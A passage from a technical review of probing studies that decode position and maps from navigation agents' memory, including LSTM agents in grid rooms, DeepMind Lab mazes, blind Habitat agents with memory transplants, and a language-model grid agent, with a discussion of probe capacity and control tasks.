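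The difference between the two rooms probably comes more from the picture than from what the agents learned. A lit room looks nearly the same wherever the agent stands, apart from one symbol. In a dark room the map shows only what the agent has come close to, so early in an episode a patch of visible floor marks its position, and many more of the probe's inputs change when the agent moves. This explanation is untested, but running the same probe on the raw map would largely test it. Until then, the first experiment is best read as a measurement of the probe. Immertreu and colleagues worried instead that the scores came directly from the input, and moved on to agents with memory.

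### Scores from the memory alone

The probes on the LSTM did better. In the table below, "hidden" and "cell" are the LSTM's two lists of 512 numbers, and the MLP probe has three layers. Each figure is the mean accuracy, in percent, for a single coordinate.

| Input block, probed state and probe | Plain | Monsters | Traps | Ultimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5, hidden, linear | 25.6 | 58.5 | 40.6 | 25.1 |
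| 5 by 5, hidden, MLP | 31.3 | 64.0 | 44.5 | 27.7 |
| 5 by 5, cell, linear | 29.9 | 62.2 | 42.6 | 26.5 |
| 5 by 5, cell, MLP | 37.4 | 67.4 | 47.3 | 30.4 |
| 3 by 3, hidden, linear | 54.8 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 27.6 |
| 3 by 3, hidden, MLP | 58.1 | 53.3 | 35.4 | 28.9 |
| 3 by 3, cell, linear | 57.5 | 50.3 | 34.2 | 28.3 |
| 3 by 3, cell, MLP | 59.7 | 54.7 | 36.3 | 30.4 |

Every accuracy is well above uniform chance. A linear probe can decode most of what the MLP probe does. The largest gap between them is 7.5 points, in the plain room with the 5 by 5 block. Probes always score slightly higher on the cell state than on the hidden state. The policy computes its move from the hidden state, so some of the position information decoded from the cell state may not be available for the current move, though it can still affect later ones.

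The differences between rooms are harder to explain. A teleportation trap destroys the agent's knowledge of where it is, so if the agent moves the same way in both rooms, its position should be harder to track in the trap room than in the plain one. But with the 5 by 5 block, the score is higher in the trap room, at 47.3% compared with 37.4%. Traps become visible once sprung and could serve as landmarks, and the trap-room agent may have learned to visit walls more often. It may also have favoured certain columns. In the plain room, shrinking the agent's view raised the best score from 37.4% to 59.7%, even though the probe then had to choose among 13 candidates instead of 11. Perhaps an agent that sees less has to remember more. Immertreu and colleagues suggest that a smaller view may hinder the agent in the harder rooms, where the scores with monsters and with traps fell, and they call for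 more quantitative work on the effects of both.

Another possibility is that agents trained in the same way differ this much by luck. The paper's standard deviations, all below 0.7 percentage points for the LSTM agents, cannot rule this out, because they come from retraining the probe, not the agent. The preprint by Immertreu and colleagues lists single scores without standard deviations, all within 1.6 points of the journal version's means, which suggests that the journal version reports new probes trained on the same agents. In preliminary runs with other block sizes and network sizes, accuracy ranged from 17% to 67%, so accuracy depends far more on the agent than on the probe's random seed.

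Several comparisons that would help to interpret the table are missing from the paper:

- the same probes on an untrained agent;
- a control task with random labels;
- the occupancy baseline;
- a statement that the training and test data came from different episodes;
- an intervention on the activations.

The paper also gives no success rates or returns, so readers cannot tell whether the agents with the highest probe scores found the staircase faster. Immertreu and colleagues propose interventions as future work. They also propose testing all the agents in the same plain room, so that differences between rooms would not affect the comparison.

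The agent's start and goal are random, so a probe could reach 59.7% in the plain room from the agent's habits alone only if the agent spent its time very unevenly across the room. The agent's memory therefore very likely held information about its position. The 25% to 30% in the ultimate room is much weaker evidence, because monsters and darkness could easily have changed where the agent spent its time. None of the scores shows that reward training put the information there, or supports the paper's further claims about world models and self models.

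### Better navigators with less decodable positions

An older study by Mirowski and colleagues reports success rates alongside probe scores, and the success rates make the probe scores harder to interpret. In 2016, they trained agents in five mazes in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment, using A3C, an algorithm that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 or 2 for each piece of fruit it collected along the way. After each success, it restarted at a random place and had to find the goal again.

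The simplest agent had no memory, and the next had one LSTM and received only the camera image. The "Nav" agents had two stacked LSTMs and also received their own velocity, last action and last reward. Most Nav agents had extra training targets. One was to predict the distance to things in view, from either the convolutional layers or the top LSTM. Another was loop closure, which means predicting whether the agent has returned to a place it visited earlier in the episode. The researchers determined the correct answers for loop closure from the agent's positions, which they computed by adding up its velocity, so agents with this target did receive some training on position.

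The position decoder was a linear classifier on the activations of the top LSTM or, for the agent without memory, on the last convolutional features. It chose among 50 locations in the small mazes, 135 in the large ones and 77 in the I-maze, so uniform random guessing would be right 2%, 0.7% and 1.3% of the time. For each design and maze, Mirowski and colleagues trained 64 agents with randomly chosen settings and decoded position from the one that earned the most reward.

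In most mazes, the better agents' positions were also easier to decode. In the small maze where the goal moved between episodes, the decoder was right 85.5% of the time for a Nav agent that predicted depth from its top LSTM, 51.1% for the plain LSTM agent and 51.8% for the agent without memory. These agents scored 91, 66 and 64 respectively. Mirowski and colleagues concluded that decoding accuracy and reward seemed to be correlated where localisation matters for reaching the goal. One exception in that maze was a Nav agent with all the extra targets, which reached 83.7% decoding accuracy but found the goal in only 81 of 100 test episodes, compared with 88 for the agent without memory.

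The I-maze is a clear exception to the pattern. It has four nearly identical arms, and the goal is hidden at the end of a different one each episode. The following table compares it to the large maze with a moving goal.

| Agent | I-maze: decoding | I-maze: score | Large maze: decoding | Large maze: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 42.2% | 102 | 30.0% | 77 |
| Plain LSTM | 87.8% | 203 | 33.4% | 51.3 |
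| Nav, depth from convolutional layers, loop closure | 68.5% | 252 | 51.0% | 106 |
| Nav, depth from top LSTM | 62.3% | 269 | 72.4% | 109 |
| Nav, both depth targets, loop closure | 61.0% | 251 | 81.5% | 102 |

Four of the five agents found the goal in every I-maze episode, and the agent without memory missed six. The plain LSTM agent's position was by far the easiest to decode, but every Nav agent scored higher and found the goal faster. The highest-scoring Nav agent took 8.8 seconds on average to first find the goal and 2.5 seconds to return to it, against 15.3 and 3.2 seconds for the plain LSTM agent. In the large maze, three Nav agents earned almost the same reward while their decoding accuracy ranged from 51.0% to 81.5%.

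Mirowski and colleagues proposed that the maze's symmetry lets one policy serve diagonally opposite arms. To check this, they plotted the LSTM's cell activations with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar cases lie close together. The plain LSTM agent's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal location, while those of the Nav agent with 68.5% accuracy formed two main clusters, each grouping opposite arms together.

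That fits the explanation, but the decoder may also have missed something, because it read only the top LSTM. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the lower LSTM gives the agent information about the current goal. If so, it may also hold some of the missing position information, and the Nav agents' full networks may have held more of it than their scores imply. Not all of the difference in reward comes from navigation either. The plain LSTM agent trained with clipped rewards, so reaching a goal gave no more reward than an apple, while the two highest-numbered designs in the table trained on the full amounts. The Nav agent with 68.5% accuracy also had clipped rewards, so its 49-point lead over the plain LSTM agent does not come from a difference in clipping.

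### Near-perfect decoding and failed plans

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, the August 2026 reproduction of a system named LeWorldModel, reports a probe that could hardly be more accurate. The system learns from recordings, without reward. An encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor learns to estimate what those numbers will be after a given series of actions. To act, the system samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal's encoding, samples new ones around them and repeats. The test environment, TwoRoom, consists of two rooms connected by a door, seen from above. The agent is visible in every image, so its position is in the input.

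The reproduction trained one model with mistakes in its input pipeline and another with those mistakes corrected. It then fitted a ridge probe, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to each model's encodings of 4,000 images, with 20% held out for testing. The probe decoded position with an $R^2$ of 0.9977 from the faulty model and 0.9971 from the corrected one. An MLP probe reached 0.9994 on both. Although the probe scores were nearly identical, the faulty model's predictor had 36 times the error of the corrected model's on new data. The faulty model's training data had included only one action in five, so its predictor lacked the information needed to determine how far the agent would move.

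With the corrected model, planning success depended on how far away the goal was:

| Goal and step limit | Corrected model | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 frames ahead, 50 steps | 94.0% | 18.0% |
| 100 frames ahead, 50 steps | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 frames ahead, 150 steps | 26.0% | 2.0% |

All three rows use the same encoder, with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Position was available throughout, but the planner tended to overshoot distant goals. Within 50 steps it ended up 116.6 units from the goal on average, slightly farther than random actions did, in an arena about 192 units across. Each row rests on 50 episodes with a single trained model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. LeWorldModel had already suggested that weak planning in TwoRoom was due to the predictor or the planner, since its encoder did well on probes.

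The same work also reports a mistake in its own evaluation. For three training runs, planning was measured in a home-made 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom that looked almost the same as the original, and it succeeded less often than random actions. A linear probe for position scored 0.9916 throughout, because it was tested on images from the original while the planner worked from images of the copy. The encodings of the copy's images were about 25 times farther from those of the original images than the original images' encodings were from each other. A position score describes only the inputs on which it was computed, so this one did not show how well position could be decoded from the images the planner used.

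Small choices in how the probe was trained also changed the scores. Probes fitted during training, on far fewer images, had given the corrected model scores between 0.9305 and 0.9525 and the faulty one between 0.9922 and 0.9974. The apparent advantage of several points shrank to 0.0006 when both models were evaluated with the same probe on the same images.

### Undecodable geometry and correct steering

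*LCLA* (Subedi, Haroon and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to drive to an object named in an instruction such as "Navigate to the chair". It first used PPO to train a teacher network that received the geometry directly: the goal's position relative to the robot, the robot's velocity, and the positions of 50 groups of obstacles. It then froze the teacher and trained a second network, the student, to produce the teacher's 256 intermediate activations from a camera image and the instruction. The teacher's final layers turned the student's output into wheel speeds.

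Subedi and colleagues used linear probes to decode the goal's position relative to the robot (an egocentric frame), not the robot's location in the room. They recorded 53,556 states in 215 episodes and, unlike most studies of this kind, say explicitly that no episode contributed to both training and test data. On the teacher's activations, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 1.000 for the goal's coordinates and its distance, and 0.989 for the distance to the nearest obstacle. Their average error in the direction of the goal was 0.03 degrees. The teacher receives the goal's coordinates as input, which makes these figures less impressive.

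On the student's activations, $R^2$ for the same quantities was close to zero. The robot still reached the goal in 90.4% of episodes in its training room, compared with 97.7% for the teacher, and in 80.5% of episodes in a room it had never seen. The low $R^2$ alone would suggest that it would wander. When Subedi and colleagues passed both sets of activations through the teacher's final layers, the outputs agreed on steering direction in 84.3% of held-out states, and their wheel speeds had correlations of 0.56 for the left wheel and 0.60 for the right.

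Subedi and colleagues take this to mean that the student keeps what the controller needs without reconstructing the geometry. The results support a slightly different wording. The student's steering is computed from its activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information about the teacher's steering as the agreement implies. If the teacher turned left and right equally often, that is at least 0.37 bits, by Fano's inequality. But if the teacher turned the same way in 84.3% of states, the agreement could imply no information at all, and the paper doesn't report a chance level. The driving results make that implausible, since a robot that always turned the same way would not reach chairs and plants all over a room. The linear probe evidently missed information that the teacher's nonlinear final layers could use. An MLP probe on the same activations would show whether they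 encode the geometry nonlinearly.

### Position as a training target

In the remaining case, the designers required the agent to report its position. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built their foraging task, ForageWorld, on Craftax, a fast survival game for training agents. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food grows back slowly in scattered patches, so to survive for long, the agent must return to places it found hundreds of steps earlier. When it dies, it starts again in a new arena. They trained its network, a GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM), with PPO.

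The extra training target was the agent's current position relative to its starting point, the centre of the arena. So if a separate decoder later finds that position in the same recurrent state, its score mostly measures how well the extra training worked.

The training target covers only the agent's present position, so it accounts less directly for the decoding of future positions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their success at predicting positions 50 to 100 steps ahead a strong indicator of planning, and they stress that no part of the training required planning or a model of the environment. Part of the result may still follow from the target. The agent moves at most one square per step in an arena 96 squares wide, and it often stays near a food patch or heads back to one. Its current position alone therefore rules out many places for the next 50 steps. A decoder on the recurrent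 state is evidence of a plan only if it predicts future positions better than a decoder given just the agent's current position and recent movement.

The agent's behaviour, which can be observed without a probe, offers some independent support. Early in an episode the agent looped out from the centre in different directions, and later it mostly travelled straight between patches it had already found. Its choice of patch depended on how recently it had been there and how much food it had found. The researchers also report that the position target improved performance in the largest arenas.

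The table below brings the experiments together. Ranges cover all the rooms, mazes and layers that a study tested.

| Agent | Position in input or loss | Probe | Score | Baselines reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immertreu and colleagues, whole map, no memory | In the input, as a symbol on the map | Linear | 25.2–35.1% (ultimate), 8.0–8.8% (traps) | Uniform chance, 6.7% |
| Immertreu and colleagues, LSTM, 5 by 5 block | Neither, with edge squares excluded | Linear and MLP | 25.1–67.4% | Uniform chance, 9.1% |
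| Immertreu and colleagues, LSTM, 3 by 3 block | Neither, with edge squares excluded | Linear and MLP | 27.6–59.7% | Uniform chance, 7.7% |
| Mirowski and colleagues, plain LSTM | Landmarks in the camera image | Linear | 33.4–88.6% | Trained agent without memory, 30.0–64.3% |
| Mirowski and colleagues, Nav agents | Landmarks and velocity in the input; loop closure in some losses | Linear | 51.0–95.4% | Trained agent without memory, 30.0–64.3% |
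| *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, two encoders | In the input, visible in every image | Linear (ridge) | $R^2$ 0.997–0.998 | None; an MLP probe for comparison, 0.999 |
| Subedi and colleagues, teacher | Goal's relative position in the input | Linear | $R^2$ 1.000 | None |
| Subedi and colleagues, student | Camera image in the input; teacher's activations as training target | Linear | $R^2$ near 0 | Teacher's activations, 1.000 |
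| Simmons-Edler and colleagues, GRU | In the loss | Linear | Above chance up to 50–100 steps into the past and future | Chance |

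## Experiments that decode a map from the agent's memory

Because each blind agent receives its current position as an input, Wijmans and colleagues decoded its earlier positions and a floor plan of the area around its path, which the input does not contain. They also copied one agent's memory into another to see whether it would help the second agent find its way.

### Blind navigation in unfamiliar houses

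The agents trained in digital copies of 483 real houses. In each episode, the agent starts at a random place and receives the goal's coordinates relative to that place. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Its other inputs are its own location and heading, its last action and a signal that the goal is near, all noise-free. It has no camera or touch sensor, so the only sign of a wall is a forward move that covers less distance than usual.

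The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in 18 houses they had never entered, but their paths were much longer than necessary. SPL, the usual measure of path efficiency, is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, averaged over all episodes, with failures counted as zero. The blind agents scored 62.9%, compared with 46% for the Bug algorithm with an oracle and 83% for an agent with a depth camera.

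The agent's memory starts empty in each episode, so when the house is new, anything the memory contains about it must come from that episode. When Wijmans and colleagues instead trained agents in a single house with fixed coordinates, the agents stored its layout in their weights. They learned the shortest paths in that house but failed every time in other houses.

The memory consists of the hidden and cell states of three LSTM layers, 3,072 numbers in all. A linear probe on these numbers detected with 98% accuracy whether the last move had caused a collision, and a probe on just ten of them reached 96%. The researchers compare these results with 50% for random guessing, but they don't report how often collisions occurred. If collisions were rare, always answering "no collision" would also score well above 50%.

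The agent also relies on much older information. Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its memory at every step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$, it almost never reached the goal. Performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000 steps, over which the agent travels 89 metres on average. An agent trained with unlimited memory may cope badly with a truncated one, so this result could overstate how much history the task requires. But agents trained with short memories from the outset showed a similar trend, and even those with a 256-step memory, the longest the researchers could feasibly train, did not match the agent with unlimited memory. Because this experiment measures behaviour, it provides evidence, which decoding alone could not, that the agent uses its long memory.

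### Decoding where the agent has been

For each $k$ from 1 to 256, the researchers trained a decoder $f_k$ with two hidden layers to predict how far, and in what direction, the agent's position $k$ steps ago lies from its present position $s_t$:

$$\hat{s}_{t-k} = s_t + f_k(\mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{c}_t).$$

The formula adds the agent's true present position, so the decoder's accuracy does not show that it can recover that position. In houses new to both the agent and the decoder, the predicted position 100 steps earlier was off by 1.0 metre on average. Decoders that received a memory state from a different episode were off by 3.2 metres.

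As with the foraging agents, a stricter baseline would give the decoder only the agent's current input. Every episode begins at the coordinate origin, so an agent now six metres north of it was probably further south 100 steps ago. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 2.2-metre improvement comes from remembering the path.

Wijmans and colleagues also conclude that the agent forgets its detours. They examined 216 episodes and marked excursions by hand, defining an excursion as a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. At least one excursion occurred in 62% of the episodes, and the average excursion lasted 101 steps. The decoders made systematic errors about positions on excursions. The researchers attribute this to the agent's limited memory, which keeps what helps the agent reach its goal and drops loops that led nowhere.

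Their measure may exaggerate the effect. They divide each error by the agent's true displacement, which is small when the agent has just walked around a loop. An error of 1 metre might then be 100% of the displacement, compared with 20% after a straight walk of 5 metres. The choice of measure changed the result when the same researchers tried to decode positions far into the future. Their decoders were worse than chance in relative error but about equal to chance in absolute error. The researchers trace the discrepancy to cases where the agent was about to double back.

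### Decoding the floor plan

The map decoder takes the agent's memory at the end of an episode and marks each square of a 96 by 96 grid as free or blocked. It is far larger than a typical position probe. Its first two layers have about 3.9 million weights, and the convolutional layers after them expand a coarse 6 by 6 image into the full grid. It makes predictions only for places within 2.5 metres of the agent's path.

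The researchers scored the maps by intersection over union (IoU). If $P$ is the set of squares that the decoder marks as free and $T$ the set that really are free, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}.$$

A perfect map scores 100%, and a map with no correct free squares scores zero. Over 5,000 episodes in unfamiliar houses, the average was 32.5%. For comparison, Wijmans and colleagues moved a network with random weights along the trained agents' paths, so that it received the same inputs, and trained a decoder on its memory too. That decoder averaged 12.5%. If the predicted and true maps each had 100 free squares, they would share 49 of them at an IoU of 32.5% and 22 at 12.5%.

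An IoU is hard to interpret by itself, because guessing can produce almost any value. Suppose that 40% of squares are free and that a decoder with no information marks a share $q$ of all squares as free at random. Its IoU will be about

$$\frac{0.4\,q}{0.4 + q - 0.4\,q},$$

which is 40% if it marks every square as free and 12% if it marks 15% of them. The comparison between trained and random weights is therefore more informative than either score. It is good evidence that training made the memory more useful to the decoder. But the gap of 20 points does not measure how much better the maps are, because one decoder may simply mark more squares as free than the other. Class-balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on free squares and the accuracy on blocked ones, avoids the problem, since guessing scores 50% whatever the proportions. For the blind agents, the paper reports only IoU.

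### How much of the map comes from the decoder

The decoder trained on hundreds of houses, so its weights encode much about what houses look like. In one of the paper's examples, the agent walks close to a wall and the decoder draws a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. The decoder can get this right even if the agent never touched the second wall. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predictions about unvisited places also depend on such regularities, and call the agent's memory "necessary but not sufficient".

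A blind agent's only evidence about a new house is its path and its collisions. Every place on the path is free of obstacles, so a decoder could draw part of the map correctly from a memory that recorded only the path. It would also fill in some of the surroundings from what it had learned about rooms and corridors.

Training the same decoder on a plain log of the path and collisions would help to show how much of the map comes from the agent's memory and how much from the decoder. If the maps decoded from the log were as good as those decoded from memory, there would be no reason to think the memory holds more than a record of the agent's movements. If the maps from memory were better, the agent had probably worked out some of the layout itself and stored it in a form that is easier to decode. The published experiments don't rule out either possibility.

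### Transplanting the memory

The strongest evidence for a map in this work comes from a memory transplant, which requires no map decoder. A first agent walks from its start S to its goal T. The researchers copy its final hidden and cell states into a second agent, which starts at S and has the same goal. In another version, the second agent starts at T and must return to S. Both agents use the same coordinates.

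The second agent, which the paper confusingly calls a "probe", is a complete navigation agent with the same design as the first, not a classifier that predicts a variable. It learns through reinforcement learning to act on the memory it starts with. The first agent's weights do not change.

With the transplanted memory, path efficiency rose from 62.9% to 85.0%. The second agent did equally well in both directions, within the margin of error, so the memory cannot be just a list of moves to replay.

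In one control, the second agent started with a memory of all zeros. In the other, it started with the memory of a random network led along the first agent's path. The second agent did no better with the random network's memory than with zeros. With the trained agent's memory, its path efficiency was 13 points higher than in either control, and its success rate was 4 points higher.

The controls therefore scored about 72%, so about 9 points of the 22-point rise did not come from the content of the memory. About 3 of those 9 points come from the choice of episodes. The second agent ran only on episodes where the first had succeeded, and the first agent's own efficiency on those episodes alone would be about 66%. The paper does not explain the other 6 points. The second agent's training may have helped, since it also excluded every episode in which a first agent had failed. Either way, a fair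 estimate of the memory's contribution is 13 points.

Much of the benefit came from leaving out loops. Wijmans and colleagues measured how far points on the first agent's path lay from the second agent's path, then subtracted how far points on the second path lay from the first. The difference is large when the first path contains detours that the second lacks. On the way from S to T, the difference was 0.52 with the trained memory, 0.21 with zeros and 0.23 with the random network's memory.

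The second agent also crossed floor the first had never visited. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. The researchers infer that the memory contains predictions about which unexplored places are free of obstacles.

A simpler memory could explain most of these results. If the first agent stored its route with the loops removed, along with which side to pass each obstacle on, the second agent could follow it in either direction. The unvisited floor is better evidence for a map, but 0.32 metres is little more than one forward step, and an agent that cuts corners will also leave the old path by some distance. The second agent had also trained in hundreds of houses, so it may have learned that the space between two visited places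 is usually open, just as the map decoder learned about corridors.

The researchers also set the second agent's position input to zero, leaving it with only the transplanted memory and its own last action. It could still often complete trips of up to 5 metres. Return trips were easier, partly because the agent could make progress by turning around and walking forward. These results show that the memory contains enough geometric information to navigate short distances.

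These results support calling the memory a map as the paper defines it, a spatial representation that makes shortcuts possible. Wijmans and colleagues concede that the results do not meet the stricter definition of a "cognitive map" by the neuroscientists John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, which requires an agent to reach a goal without being given its starting location. The transplant also does not show whether the first agent used the same information for its own navigation. To find out, a researcher would have to edit that agent's activations while it was walking.

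### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues repeated the map decoding with agents that had a depth camera as well as the position sensor. These agents receive far more information about walls, so one might expect better maps. The results were mixed:

| Agent | Weights | IoU | Class-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Trained | 32.5% | Not reported |
| Blind | Random | 12.5% | Not reported |
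| Depth camera | Trained | 40.1% | 61.8% |
| Depth camera | Random | 42.9% | 53.1% |

The random network with a camera has the highest IoU in the table, but its class-balanced accuracy is only 3 points above guessing. A high IoU can therefore come from a memory that gives the decoder very little information. The trained agent's class-balanced accuracy is higher, at 61.8%, but the decoded map is still poor. The researchers conclude that the experiment provides no convincing evidence either way. The transplant could not settle the question, because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path and a second agent would have no room to improve.

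Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds the easiest solution that works. An agent that sees the walls around it can steer by what is in view, so it has less need to store them than a blind agent, which has no such alternative. They add that a sighted agent might keep a sparser representation, such as a graph of connected places, and get the details from its camera. A decoder for free and blocked squares could easily miss such a graph.

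Later results for sighted agents are more positive. *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents* (Janny, Poirier and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that steer a real robot using a camera and depth sensors. It reports that the agents' memory encodes information about the scene's structure and the area already explored.

### A language model with the grid in its prompt

The agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. Before each move, it receives a prompt showing the entire grid as text, with numbered rows and columns and one symbol per square, such as A for the agent and G for the goal. The researchers first tried hiding the unexplored squares, but they left that version for future work because the model ran into walls and returned to known dead ends, and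 the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also backtracked needlessly.

A decoded map can show how much information about the grid the model has gathered at the tokens (units of text) the probe reads. It cannot show that the model built a map from experience, because the input contains the whole map. The probe reads activations from three tokens that come after the grid and contain no part of it, so the model must have carried over any information about the grid found there. The model doesn't need to carry over the whole grid, because its attention layers can retrieve details from the grid's own tokens when it computes the next move.

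The probe takes the activations and the coordinates $x$ and $y$ of one square, and classifies that square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding. Repeating this for every square produces a map. On 11 by 11 grids, the MLP probe is 75.7% accurate and the linear probe is 39.1% accurate, which the researchers take as a sign that the model encodes its environment nonlinearly.

The design of the linear probe undermines this conclusion. Its score for class $c$ is

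$$\mathbf{w}_c \cdot \mathbf{h} + \alpha_c x + \beta_c y + b_c,$$

where the activations $\mathbf{h}$ and the coordinates contribute separately. Changing the activations raises or lowers the "agent" score by the same amount on every square, so the probe cannot favour one square in one grid and a different square in another. It would fail even if two units in the model simply output the agent's row and column. Only a probe that combines activations with coordinates, as an MLP can, is able to locate anything.

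A fairer linear test would predict the agent's row and column from the activations alone. The study reports a result of this kind for the number of steps to the goal. The linear probe predicted that number about as well as the MLP did, with an $R^2$ of 0.42 compared with the MLP's 0.40 before the model had reasoned about its move.

The MLP probe found 72% to 100% of the squares that held the agent (its recall), but its precision, the share of squares labelled "agent" that really held the agent, was low. For example, a probe that labels ten neighbouring squares "agent" has a recall of 100% if one of them is right, but a precision of 10%. The training encouraged the probe to label too many squares "agent", because the researchers repeated examples of rare classes until every class was equally common, although a real grid has only one agent square.

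The probe's most probable square was, on average, less than two steps from the agent's true position even on 15 by 15 grids, where a random guess would be off by eight or nine. The activations therefore contain the agent's approximate position.

The probe recovered walls poorly, and its overall accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how well a probe would do from the coordinates alone. The example grid in the prompt is surrounded by a wall. If the test grids are too, a probe could identify 40 of the 121 squares on an 11 by 11 grid as walls from their coordinates alone. Overall accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterward. The researchers suggest that by then the activations mostly concern the next action.

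They also checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% on average were optimal on the decoded one. They interpret this as the model acting sensibly on inaccurate beliefs. A fair share of these matches could be coincidence, since two of the four possible moves are often optimal. A comparison with maps decoded from other grids would show how large that share is. Across all moves, 82.5% were optimal on the decoded maps and about 87% on the true grids, so the model probably chose its moves using details of the grid that the probe did not recover.

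## Testing the probe: capacity and control tasks

The map decoder for the blind agents could draw a corridor wall that its agent had never touched, because the decoder had learned what houses look like. A position probe can also supply part of the answer itself, rather than reading it from the activations. How much it can supply depends on its capacity, the range of functions it can represent.

### A column that only the probe computes

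Suppose an agent in a room 15 squares wide stores two numbers about its east–west position. One unit, $s$, outputs +1 if the agent last touched the west wall and −1 if it last touched the east wall. Another, $d$, counts how many squares the agent now is from that wall's edge column. An agent that only needs to know how far it has come from the wall behind it needs nothing more. Its column is $1+d$ after the west wall and $15-d$ after the east wall, which a single formula covers:

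$$x = 8 + s(d-7).$$

No unit outputs $x$, and a linear probe cannot compute it because the formula for $x$ multiplies $s$ by $d$. Each column corresponds to two memory states, $(+1, x-1)$ and $(-1, 15-x)$, and the midpoint between them is $(0, 7)$ for every column. If a linear probe scored column 4 highest in both of its states, it would also score column 4 highest at the midpoint. The same would hold for column 10, but only one column can score highest there. The probe can therefore get at most one column right in both states. If all 30 states are equally common, its accuracy is at most 16 in 30, or 53%.

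An MLP probe needs only three hidden units to compute the column correctly in every case. One outputs $d$ after the west wall and zero otherwise, another does the same for the east wall, and the third indicates which wall it was. The memory contains enough information to determine the column, but only the probe computes it.

A large probe can also act as a lookup table. If an agent takes similar routes in every episode, similar activations recur, and the probe can memorize the right column for each. These memorized answers also work on held-out episodes, so held-out accuracy does not reveal the memorization.

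### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks to measure this ability. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of English words, with 45 possible tags, from the first layer of ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each word a random tag, drawn roughly in proportion to how common the real tags are, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, every "dog" in the training and test data was labeled an adverb.

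ELMo's vectors cannot encode these tags, which did not exist when ELMo was trained. The probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise the word's tag. It can do so only for words that occur in its training data, which sets a ceiling on control accuracy. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

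| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on the real task may come from its capacity alone. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights helped at the right settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help, although it was the most popular way to constrain probes.

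They also used selectivity to compare layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4 points). They explain this by saying that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer, so a probe can rely on word identity there. If so, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, which matters a great deal for decoding position.

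### Random labels for squares

The most direct way to adapt the control task to an agent is to give each square of the room a random label and keep it for every visit. A word's real tag depends partly on the sentence, but an agent's column and its random label both depend only on the square, so a probe needs information about the agent's position to predict either one. High accuracy on the control labels therefore shows that the activations distinguish individual squares.

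How well a linear probe learns such labels depends on the form in which the network stores position. Take a room of 11 by 11 squares and 11 possible labels:

- *One unit per square.* Each unit is active only when the agent is on its square. A linear probe connects each unit to its square's label and gets every case right, for random labels as well as columns. Its selectivity is zero.
- *Two smooth coordinates.* One unit outputs the column $x$ and another the row $y$. A linear probe finds the column by giving column $k$ the score $kx - k^2/2$, which is highest when $k$ is closest to $x$. Random labels defeat it. If it assigns label 7 to two squares, it must also assign label 7 to every square on the line between them, and it has only 33 adjustable numbers for 121 independent labels. It can pick up a few lucky clusters. Its selectivity is high.

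Both networks store the agent's exact position and are tested with the same probe, so low selectivity may reflect how a network encodes position rather than a fault in the probe. An MLP probe with enough hidden units could separate all 121 squares in the smooth code too, and its selectivity would drop toward zero.

Swapping numbers between whole columns does not work as a control for a classifier. The classifier treats the numbers as arbitrary labels, so its accuracy stays the same. A regression probe does use the numerical values. As a control for that probe, a researcher could permute the coordinates among the squares once and keep the permuted values for every visit.

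Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used permuted coordinates in an experiment on the locations of cities. They trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from language models' vectors for city names, repeated the training ten times with the targets randomly permuted, and reported

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

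For the large version of BERT, this came to 0.555 with a linear probe and 0.585 with an MLP probe. The average error across models was between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres, so a probe can beat this control and still be very inaccurate. The control is also weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a word keeps the same random tag each time it occurs, so the probe can memorise the tags. Here, the probe can't use one city's permuted location to predict the next city's. The control error is therefore close to what a probe would get with no information, and is little use for judging the probe's capacity.

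### Labels for views, episodes and time steps

Control labels can also depend on something other than the square. The choice determines what a probe has to read from the activations to predict them:

| Control labels | What predicts them | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| One random label per square | The agent's square | How much easier columns are to read than arbitrary sets of squares |
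| One random label per distinct view | The current observation | Accuracy beyond the probe's ability to memorise views |
| One random label per episode | Anything that identifies the episode | Overlap between training and test data |
| One random label per time step | The time since the episode began | Accuracy beyond the probe's ability to read a clock |
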